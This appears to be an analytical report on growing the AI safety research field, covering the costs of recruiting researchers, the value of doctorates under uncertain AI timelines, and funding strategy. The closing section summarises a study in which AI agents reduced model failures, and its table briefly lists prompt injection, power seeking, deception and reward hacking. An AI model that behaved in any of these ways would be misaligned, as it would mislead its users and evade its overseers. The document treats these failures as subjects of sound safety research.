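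Persuading 45 professors to change direction would cost $180 million at $4 million each. That is 5% of the 900 professors whom CSET counted as able to supervise AI doctorates. Coefficient Giving's team spent more than $150 million in 2025 on bringing people into the field, so this is expensive but not impossible. The money would also pay for the research itself, including students. Machine learning professors are probably cheaper to redirect than biomedical scientists, because they can use their programming skills and computers equally well on a new topic, while a biologist may need new equipment and years to learn a new specialty.

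Choosing the right professors matters more than the size of the grant. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to the grant's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A safety funder should start with people who already study how models fail or how they work internally. Doubling the grant to attract database specialists would probably do much less.

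Myers has reported conflicting results on how long the change lasts. In the 2019 post, Myers reported that winners published more than losers, and closer to the NIH's chosen topic, but that both effects faded after four to five years. In the 2023 slides, Myers reported that the changes of direction persisted. The difference matters a lot to anyone building a field for the long term, but much less if the deadline is in the early 2030s, because a professor who works on safety for four years and then returns to another subject will have helped before the deadline.

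Targeted grants may also be better value than these costs suggest. The 2020 paper found that more productive scientists may have applied for them, which could more than offset the extra cost. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant purely to help scientists change their laboratories' focus. A safety funder could try one that pays a professor to spend a term reading and visiting a safety team before proposing a project.

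### Whether converts do good work

Hill and colleagues found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that scientists who move far from their earlier work tend to have less impact, and that the same pattern held among scientists who moved into COVID-19 research. The likely explanation, summarised by Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, is that a scientist's expertise, reputation and contacts from the old field are less useful in the new one.

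Evaluator 1 (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, praised the data in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* but thought the benefits of changing direction needed closer study. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards. If unfamiliar work takes longer to win recognition, counting citations too early will make it look worse than it is.

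Citations are an imperfect measure of the value of safety work. A test that leads one company to delay a dangerous model could be very valuable and still get few citations. But the reasons behind the penalty apply to safety too. Newcomers may not know which problems people have already solved, or which results a company could use. This strengthens the case for pairing them with experienced safety researchers.

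COVID-19 showed how quickly scientists can change subject. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* tracked the spread of authors across scientific topics from February 2020 to July 2021 and found that a substantial number of scientists from distant fields began to publish on the disease. COVID-19 authors' usual subjects were more varied than the subjects of the COVID-19 papers, which suggests that many had left their main topic rather than studying how COVID-19 related to it.

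AI safety would be unlikely to attract researchers today the way COVID-19 did in 2020. Hardly any scientist doubted then that the pandemic was happening, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The pandemic also stopped much other research, so many scientists had time for something new. A serious AI accident might produce similar agreement, but possibly too late for the new research to help.

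### Changing subject at the start of a doctorate

Students can change subject much more easily than established scientists. Xiang and colleagues analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. They found that 38.5% of applicants wanted to enter a different field from their previous degree, and they used the text of published abstracts to measure how far apart the two fields were.

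With grades, test scores and other differences accounted for, applicants who made an average-sized change had a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a normal rate of 15%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Those who enrolled were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 19%. They published about as much as other students and received about as many citations.

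If the lower graduation rate applied evenly throughout a 5.7-year doctorate, it would add about eight months. Few students graduate in the early years, so the typical delay is probably shorter. Some students who change field may also drop out rather than finish late. The comparison also can't show how the same students would have done in their original field.

Many future safety researchers wouldn't face even this admissions penalty. A computing graduate who writes a computing thesis on AI safety has not changed field by this measure, whereas a physicist who moves into machine learning has. A reference from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although the result was statistically significant with only two of the three measures of distance that Xiang and colleagues tried. A fellowship could help a physicist get such a reference, since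 many mentors publish in machine learning.

### Where new doctorates go

Most new AI PhD graduates join companies. Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth in new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024 went to academia, and that the share going to industry "stayed flat". But Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post about the same report, puts industry's share at 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024.

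The two accounts are consistent if the number of graduates going to industry stayed flat while their share fell. By Boston's percentages, about 279 of the 362 new AI PhD graduates went to industry in 2022, and about 277 of 442 did in 2024. About 140 went to academia in 2024, compared with at most 83 in 2022. Some of these academics will have taken temporary postdoctoral posts, but others may already be able to supervise students.

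Broader figures are similar. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that 70% of people with AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023. Among American computing doctorates whose jobs CRA knew, the share in industry rose only slightly, from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025.

None of these figures separates safety from capabilities research. Glass.ai found that about 3.4% of staff at four leading AI companies worked on safety. Applying that share to the 277 graduates who joined industry in 2024 gives a very crude estimate of about nine going into safety. The true number could be well above that, because new PhDs are more likely to do research than the average employee. It could also be lower, because many graduates joined companies with no safety team, including banks.

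Universities' own contribution is just as unclear. If the 140 who stayed in academia chose safety topics at the same rate as authors at the 2026 conferences, 8.3%, about 12 of them would work on safety. Both estimates are small compared with the 804 conference papers from outside the safety field, most of which must have come from people who were already in research or still studying for their degrees. CRA could improve these estimates fairly easily by asking departments whether their graduates' new jobs mainly involve safety.

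### Whether training speeds up capabilities research

Most people with AI PhDs join companies, so funding more AI PhDs could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Fortune reports that AI companies want these graduates because their training helps improve models and increase revenue. Someone who studies machine learning to work on safety can later take a capabilities job, perhaps because it pays several times as much.

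The harm done by trained researchers who go into capabilities work depends on the sizes of the two fields. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, and a programme trains 100 people, of whom 30 go into safety, 60 into capabilities and 10 into something else. That adds 3% to the safety field but only 0.2% to the capabilities field. If the deadline was five years away and progress depended only on the number of researchers, the 60 would bring it forward by about four days. Over the five years, the 30 would do as much safety research as the existing field does in 55 days.

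On these assumptions, the programme does more good than harm unless it sends more than 30 people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. This 30-to-1 ratio is close to the current ratio of other staff to safety staff at the leading companies. Expanding AI doctorates in general might therefore do little for the balance, but a programme whose graduates mostly choose safety would clearly improve it.

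The example assumes that every researcher contributes equally, which is unlikely. An exceptional graduate who joins a leading company could contribute far more than a 1/30,000 share. But capabilities research also depends on chips and money, so each additional researcher may speed it up by less than the example suggests. Companies can also hire worldwide, so someone else would probably fill the post if the graduate hadn't trained.

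Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped invent, trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. It was partly safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Supporters can reply that companies had strong reasons to find such a method anyway, and that models that follow instructions are safer. Critics can answer that finding it sooner still sped up the industry. This part of the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

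The concern that safety work can also advance capabilities should affect what funders pay for. Better ways to train models are more likely to improve products than tests for deception or ways to monitor AI agents. The concern also favours persuading existing researchers to switch to safety over training new people. A professor who switches from trying to make models more powerful to looking for ways they could deceive their users adds to safety research and also leaves one fewer person working on capabilities.

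### What academics can study without the largest models

The topics of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 give some idea of what academics can do with limited computing power and little access to the most advanced models. This table excludes four small topics with a total of 39 papers.

| Topic | Papers | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | study how models represent and process information |
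| Alignment training | 457 | train models to pursue intended aims |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | make models resist inputs designed to fool them |
| Red-teaming | 286 | try to make models misbehave, to find weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | build protections against harmful use or behaviour |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | supervise AI on work that people struggle to check |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | test whether models could do serious harm |
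| Monitoring | 53 | watch for bad behaviour while a model runs |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | study risks when several AI systems interact |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | study models that mislead people or hide their aims |
| Agent foundations | 27 | develop theories of goals, beliefs and decisions |
| Control | 9 | limit the damage a model could do if it had harmful aims |
| Model organisms | 5 | give models known flaws on purpose, to study them |

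Just over half of the papers are on interpretability, adversarial robustness or red-teaming. Researchers can do much of this work on small models, or on larger ones that anyone can download. They can also red-team a company's model by sending it questions, without access to its internals.

Access doesn't explain all the gaps. A university group can train a small model to have a known flaw, called a model organism, and then check whether a detection method finds the flaw. Yet the conferences accepted only five papers on model organisms in eight years. The topic is fairly new, and safety organisations often publish such work as reports or blog posts instead. Each paper has only one label, so some work on control may appear under monitoring. Even so, model organisms are a reasonable choice for a professor looking for a neglected topic that doesn't need a huge budget.

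Some safety problems need hardly any computing. Levine describes five stages in building an AI system: define what it should do, decide how to measure that, train it, test it and deploy it. Machine learning researchers concentrate on training and testing, and depend on mathematicians, philosophers and economists for much of the first two stages. Mistakes in those two stages can undo good engineering later. If a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but measures success by the time they spend on the site, the system may learn to show them things that make them angry or anxious.

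Levine also argues that interpretability could become more important because newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Companies now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, so they will need some way to read a model's internal state. Mathematicians can study what a learned concept is, or how to train a model so that its reasoning is easier to follow, before anyone tries their ideas on a large model.

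### What independence adds

Academics can also publish findings that a company might redact for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. A professor who finds the same weakness in several companies' models can name all of them and publish the method so others can check it.

Most researchers who wrote the conference papers don't work for the leading companies. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. Papers from outside the safety field also depend less on Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder.

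University researchers are less independent where most graduates hope for jobs in industry. A doctoral student may hesitate to embarrass a company that could employ them in two years, and so may a professor who relies on a company for computing. Professors with permanent posts and public funding are freer to criticise companies, although they may know less about the newest systems. A company could give them access to unreleased models, but if it can withdraw that access after an unwelcome result, it has some control over what they publish. If access came through a government institute or a group of universities, the company would not be the one deciding whether to withdraw it.

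## Whether to start training when the deadline is uncertain

Premise 4 is that training people now does more good than spending the same effort on direct work. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, gave a blunt reason to doubt this. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, quotes his 2025 remark that AI would be "gone by the time you finish a PhD". According to Entrepreneur, he expected most of AI's problems to be solved within the five to seven years a PhD takes. Tarifi, who has a doctorate in AI, was talking about AI careers in general, and suggested studying a narrower subject such as AI for biology, or not getting a degree at all. But the same objection applies to safety research if AGI arrives before the student graduates.

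The remark treats an uncertain date as a known one. If there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls within five years, a five-year doctorate has a 50% chance of finishing too late. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. His own median for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the earliest, gave only a 27% chance at the time that AI would match top experts at nearly all intellectual work by 2028, his single most likely year. He has since moved his forecasts earlier, but they are still uncertain.

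Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He lists a doctorate as another slow project of this kind. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have much effect, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

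But the 80% comes from Ord's forecast. If someone's median forecast is 18 months and the risk stays the same each year, a five-year project has only about a 10% chance of finishing in time, and Tarifi would be nearly right.

### Early work and late work

In 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* asked which work people should do decades before a threat to humanity's future and which they should leave until it is close. Research on a specific danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that the real danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

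Education, recruitment and working out which problems to tackle all benefit from an early start. Students have more years to use what they learn, and recruits can bring in others. Ord thought an early hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as usual. Research in which each result depends on the last also needs an early start, but he didn't know how early.

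In 2014 these arguments favoured building the field over direct work. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, more than 25 years away. He expected the best career advice to change as the date approached, first from building a movement to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. For anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts, the last stage has already arrived, so his reasoning now supports direct work.

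Growth in particular takes time. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. A community growing at 25% takes about ten years to grow tenfold, and one growing at 10% takes about 24. A good recruiter may beat the average rate, but three years is too short for anything close to a tenfold return.

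Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do some direct work early even when the deadline is probably distant. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on making it safe can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the effort than if it arrives late, when many more people will have had time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done. Under that assumption, going from 100 person-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra person-year helps about ten times as much when added to 100 as when added to 1,000.

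He used this to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

value of S work / value of L work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford were 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but on these figures extra work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival.

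A second model assumed that effort attracts more effort, so that the main benefit of work today is the growth it causes. This model replaces the last two ratios with one, the work already done on L divided by the work already done on S, for which the median estimate was 3. The product is then 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and favoured a portfolio of separate efforts. The individual estimates varied so much that using one researcher's instead of another's could reverse the answer.

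Early arrival looks far more likely now than it did to those researchers, so work aimed at that case is more valuable in both models. The first model is a reason for caution about training, because a student who graduates in five years mostly helps in the cases where other people have also had five more years to work on the problem.

### How much better a trained researcher has to be

Suppose someone can start safety research now or train for five years first. If they start now, they produce 1 unit of research per year. If they train first, they produce *a* units per year during training and *m* units per year afterwards. The chance that the deadline falls after training ends is *q*.

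If the risk of the deadline is the same every year, the expected time left never changes while the deadline hasn't arrived. Call it N years. Somebody who works now can expect to produce N in total. For a trainee, (1 − q)N of those expected years fall during training and qN fall afterwards, so the expected total is a(1 − q)N + mqN. Dividing both totals by N shows that training wins when

m > (1 − a(1 − q)) / q

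With a median deadline of five years, q is 0.5. If the trainee is 30% as productive as someone working full time, training contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The years after graduation must contribute the other 0.85, and they are only half the expected time, so m must exceed 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7.

The table uses a = 0.3 throughout, which is a guess. Its last column applies the same formula to one year of training, roughly the length of a fellowship with an extension.

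| Median deadline | Risk each year | Chance that it falls after five years | m needed for five years' training | m needed for one year's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 37% | 10% | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 21% | 31% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 13% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 7% | 71% | 1.3 | 1.05 |

If the deadline were certain to come in exactly three years, only the research done as a student could justify a five-year doctorate. When the deadline is uncertain, with a median of three years, a doctorate is worth starting if it makes someone at least two and a half times as productive, because there is almost a one in three chance of graduating in time and many working years could follow. A tripling in the quality of someone's research, which is a guess at what a doctorate might achieve, would be enough at a median of three years but far too little at 18 months.

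Useful research during training lowers the m needed to make training worthwhile. With a median deadline of three years, m has to exceed 3.2 if the student produces nothing useful before graduating, 2.5 if a is 0.3, and 1.9 if a is 0.6. A student who was already as productive as a full-time researcher would gain from any improvement, however early the deadline. A student worried about time should therefore look for a supervisor who will let them start on safety problems in the first year.

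If a two-year slowdown moved the median deadline from three years to five, the required improvement would fall from 2.5 to 1.7, and a doctorate that doubled somebody's output would become worth starting. This assumes that the slowdown permanently lowers the yearly risk from 21% to 13%. If companies instead stop for two years and then resume at the old pace, the median still moves to five years, but the required improvement only falls to about 2.3. The student has an even chance of graduating in time in both cases. But a student who does so can expect only 4.3 more years before the deadline after a temporary stop, compared with 7.2 if the yearly risk stays lower. A pause is therefore worth much more to a student if companies use it to make later development safer.

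### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts a year of work equally whether the deadline is early or late, which favours training. Suppose somebody thinks a median of 1.5 years and a median of 10 are equally likely. The required improvement is 7.4 in the early case and 1.3 in the late one. The midpoint is over 4, but the formula gives only 1.4, because the late case contains nearly seven times as many expected years of work and so counts for more. If Cotton-Barratt is right about diminishing returns, an extra year of work is worth more in the early case, where the whole field will have done less. If it is worth nearly seven times as much, enough to offset the difference in expected years, the required improvement rises to 2.0.

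In a post for the blog Multiplier, tlevin makes a similar adjustment for a two-year master's in public policy that makes someone 40% more effective. If AI were certain to transform the world at the end of 2033, five years of work with the degree would be worth the same as seven years without it, because 5 × 1.4 = 7. tlevin then replaces the single date with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions, some of which may come after AGI. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later, which makes getting the degree better than starting work immediately.

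But one person may have more influence over decisions that come early, when fewer people are working on them and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. tlevin counts influence before 2029 three times as heavily as influence in 2029–2036, and influence after 2036 a third as heavily. With these weights, about 44% of the total falls before 2029, and getting the degree is the worse choice. To break even, it would have to double the person's effectiveness rather than raise it by 40%.

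The formula for a doctorate can use the same figures if q is the share of importance that falls after training. For a five-year doctorate starting in January 2027, q is about 0.66 before the adjustment for influence, so m has to exceed 1.4, and about 0.38 after it, which raises the threshold to 2.1. The weights therefore matter as much as the timeline. tlevin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong.

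The formula also assumes that someone who doesn't enrol can start full-time safety research immediately, but fellowships turn away most applicants and many fellows struggle to find jobs afterwards. If a person would otherwise spend half their time on job applications and unrelated work, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.5. At a median of three years, m then only has to exceed 0.9, so the doctorate is the better choice even if it teaches nothing.

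People with good jobs also learn while they work, so a doctorate has to teach more than the job would. If five years in a strong team would make someone 50% more productive by the time the student graduates, m has to be 0.5 higher at every median.

The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. Many of the short forecasts put most of the risk in the next few years. If the deadline hasn't come by 2030, perhaps because progress has stalled or governments have stepped in, the risk each year after that might be much lower. Someone who graduates in 2032 could then have decades to work, which strengthens the case for training. But if the risk rises every year as AI improves, they would have less time than the formula assumes.

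Premise 4 also covers the supervisor's effort, and here training looks better. A researcher who gives a student two hours a week uses about 5% of a 40-hour week. If the researcher's time is worth three times a beginner's, those hours are worth 0.15 a year in the units above, while the student produces 0.3. Supervision is then a net gain even if the deadline arrives before graduation, as long as the student wouldn't otherwise have worked on safety. If a student gives up a full-time safety job to enrol, the field loses 0.7 a year on top of the supervisor's time. The best recruits for doctoral places are therefore people who wouldn't otherwise join the field, such as computing students who were going to write a thesis on something else.

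### Advice for someone deciding now

Some career advisers say that how well a person suits a doctoral programme matters much more than timelines in deciding whether to do one. This is about right for medians between five and ten years, because the required improvement falls only from 1.7 to 1.3 over that range, and a good supervisor could easily make a bigger difference. It is wrong for very early medians. Moving the median from three years to 18 months raises the required improvement from 2.5 to 7.4, and hardly anybody suits a doctorate well enough to make up for that.

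Applying to a PhD is a separate decision from enrolling, and a much smaller commitment. Bilal Chughtai made this point in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for junior safety researchers, particularly those who had finished a fellowship and had no firm plans. He estimated that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, plus a fee of around $80 per application. In the comments, one reader reported a ChatGPT estimate of 43 to 59 hours for a single application. Another called such estimates wildly high and said they had once applied in two weeks and received an offer. Getting references takes the longest, so applicants should ask for those first.

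Someone who applies in December 2026 doesn't have to decide until about September 2027. By then they will have seen most of the year named in the shortest forecasts. Someone who doesn't apply usually has to wait another year to start. If an applicant has a one in five chance of getting a suitable place and still wanting it, two weeks of work on applications avoid an average of about ten weeks' delay. Chughtai was unsure about a doctorate when he applied, became more convinced over the following year, and was glad to have the offers.

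He also argues that students can leave if something better comes up. If a student is 30% as productive as a full-time researcher, quitting after two years means losing the equivalent of 1.4 years of work, compared with 3.5 years for staying all five. But Chughtai warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and harm other people in AI safety, presumably because a professor who has lost one such student may hesitate to take another.

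Leaving early also works only if the student gets a warning in time. In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that uncertainty about timelines probably won't clear up until the events are upon us. A student who waits for proof that AI is about to automate research may get it too late to find a job and do anything useful. It would be safer to agree with the supervisor on regular reviews, perhaps once a year, and to keep in touch with safety teams that might hire at short notice.

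Delaney's *What timelines to act on* tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. If the median is five years away and the chance of arrival stays constant from year to year, the 30th percentile is about 2.6 years away, halfway through a doctorate started now. One of his reasons is that people can usually switch from a short plan to a long one if AI takes longer than expected, but can't recover lost time if it arrives early. Somebody who takes a safety job in 2027 can still apply for a doctorate in 2029. But some slow work, such as building a community, can't begin at the last minute, and junior people will have more influence if AI arrives later. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh every possible date.

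He also thinks two people with the same forecast should often do different things. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He set out three possibilities, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior official can change a policy this year, whereas a new graduate usually has little influence yet.

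For people who want to move quickly, Todd recommends taking a short course, producing a piece of work to show employers, and asking target organisations what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. He says people without an AI background can get into policy, communications or operations work in a couple of months. An experienced accountant can help a safety nonprofit almost at once, but only people who already have most of the skills can move into research that quickly.

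Rodriguez reports an argument from Claire Zabel, who leads work at the funder Coefficient Giving on projects for the case where transformative AI comes soon. If only a year is left and switching jobs takes three months, a quarter of the year is gone before any useful work begins. Waiting another month uses up a ninth of the remaining nine months, or 11%. Zabel's example assumes a fixed window, as Tarifi's remark did, but the resulting error is much smaller for a short plan. If the deadline is a year away on average and equally likely to come at any moment, three months of preparation takes up about 22% of the expected time instead of 25%.

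The same three months are only 2.5% of a ten-year window, so the argument gives most people little reason to skip preparation that would make them noticeably better. It is strongest for someone who is already qualified and has been putting off the decision. A first-year undergraduate who dropped out because of it would probably gain very little research time, because few safety teams would hire them.

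### What a funder can do that a student cannot

A student eventually has to choose one route, but a funder can pay for doctoral places, fellowships and experienced converts at once.

Diminishing returns make this more than a matter of caution. Suppose the value of safety work rises with its logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. A quick route, such as hiring researchers from other fields, helps whether the deadline is early or late. Doctorates help only if it falls after graduation, but in that case each dollar spent on them buys k times as much useful work. Leaving aside what students produce before they graduate, the best share of the budget to spend on doctorates is

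(qk − 1) / (k − 1)

or nothing if qk is less than 1. If k is 3, a funder whose median deadline is three years away should spend nothing on doctorates, one with a median of five years should spend 25%, and one with a median of ten years should spend 56%. A student with a five-year median and the same threefold benefit should simply enrol, because one career is too small for the returns to diminish.

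The formula gives the best share for the whole field, not for each funder. If 25% is right and other funders are spending only 10% on doctorates, a small funder should spend its entire budget on them. Nobody seems to know the actual split. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting too heavily on early arrival, while tlevin doubts that the field's current allocation is far from what the adjusted figures imply. Delaney suggests measuring the split, and the large funders could do much of that from their own grant records.

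MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought gives another reason for funders to look further ahead than researchers. If AI automates its own development by the end of 2027, the field will probably run short of capable people before it runs short of money, because new projects can't train staff fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well. Experienced researchers who can start work on the problem immediately have the most influence if the deadline is early. Funders have more influence if automation comes around 2035, because their money will have had time to build organisations and train people. MacAskill and Taylor describe the note as rough, and its estimates of how good the future would be in each case are especially speculative. The argument about spending is better supported, because it depends only on the shortage of senior staff that employers already report.

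Some quick routes can still use more money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes two that opened in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of technical safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build the organisation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is starting a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027. If the institute succeeds, it could recruit about as many researchers within a year as British and North American universities produce through safety doctorates, and most of them would already have finished their training.

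Ord told Wiblin that broad timelines call for a balanced portfolio, though he agreed that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages. A portfolio of people is harder to balance than one of money. If every training route relies on the same few senior safety researchers, a new fellowship may take mentors away from doctoral students, and funding several routes does not really diversify the portfolio.

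A funder can add fellowship places within months, but a doctoral place for autumn 2027 needs a willing professor and committed funding before departments finish making offers in the spring. It makes sense to settle the 2027 doctoral places first and decide on the 2028 intake a year later, when it will be clearer whether companies have slowed down and whether the forecasts for 2027 were right.

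## Whether AI will do the research first

Premise 5 is that human researchers will still matter when the trainees are ready. The objection is that extra people will add little if AI systems can do safety research before the trainees finish. A student who enrols in autumn 2027 and graduates in 2032 might find that companies can run thousands of AI systems that are better researchers than they are, for a few dollars an hour each.

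The objection holds only if AI systems can do the kind of research the student trained for, and if somebody without that training can trust the results.

The forum post *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that AI could outdo human researchers through scale. Human research capacity grows by about 5% a year, while the number of AI researchers that people could run has been growing 25-fold a year. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people do now, three years of such growth would take it to more than 15 times the present human total. Doubling the number of doctorates would add little by comparison. But this calculation only counts copies, and a thousand copies that all choose the same bad experiment contribute no more than one copy would.

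A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028. The reader guessed that about half of the people who start working on AI safety or seriously studying it in the next year will always be worse at research than the most capable AI systems, and concluded that programmes should already put less effort into attracting complete beginners.

Being overtaken by AI during training would be worse than being overtaken late in a career, because trainees would never have any productive years. METR put the best models' time horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, in spring 2028. A student who enrolled in autumn 2027 would still be on a first project then. But METR measured the trend mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, so it may not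 apply to much of safety research.

Another reader replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. In this reader's view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake and from building tools that help companies or countries coordinate. The reader also thought that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially with AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

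The first reader agreed that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but expected that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors, because mentors would gain nothing from working with them. The reader also expected that another agent would soon take over even the job of managing a group of AI agents, unless the person doing it knew enough about safety to add something.

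If most of the good comes from work other than research, the field may still need newcomers, but universities have less reason to train them as researchers. The point about AI filling the gaps is more useful to supporters of training. Asya Bergal's observation that people often do useful work within a year supports it, though AI systems are also improving during that year. The answer depends on which parts of research these systems can already do.

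### Fixing failures that researchers can measure

Anthropic has produced some of the best evidence for the objection. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
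| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | states under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
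| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions.

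The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps it closed. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 20% of three gaps would score 34%, but if it made no progress on one of the benchmarks, it would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

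The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

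Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. This was a serious handicap, because an idea that fails on one benchmark gets zero even if a small change would have fixed it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck in the measurements inflates it.

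The number of attempts matters even without luck. Suppose the quality of people's and agents' ideas follows the same bell curve. The best of 150 ideas will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of four will be about one above. People proposed roughly four ideas for each failure. The experiment therefore can't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150, so making many attempts is a real advantage.

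A second test is more worrying for anyone training to direct research. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the AI choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. However, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, which settled much of what a research lead normally decides.

The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on that problem instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run with the survey and one without.

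Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a company would need, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a simulated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. An AI system can therefore do a good part of this work on a model at least as capable as itself, as long as somebody knows which failures to look for.

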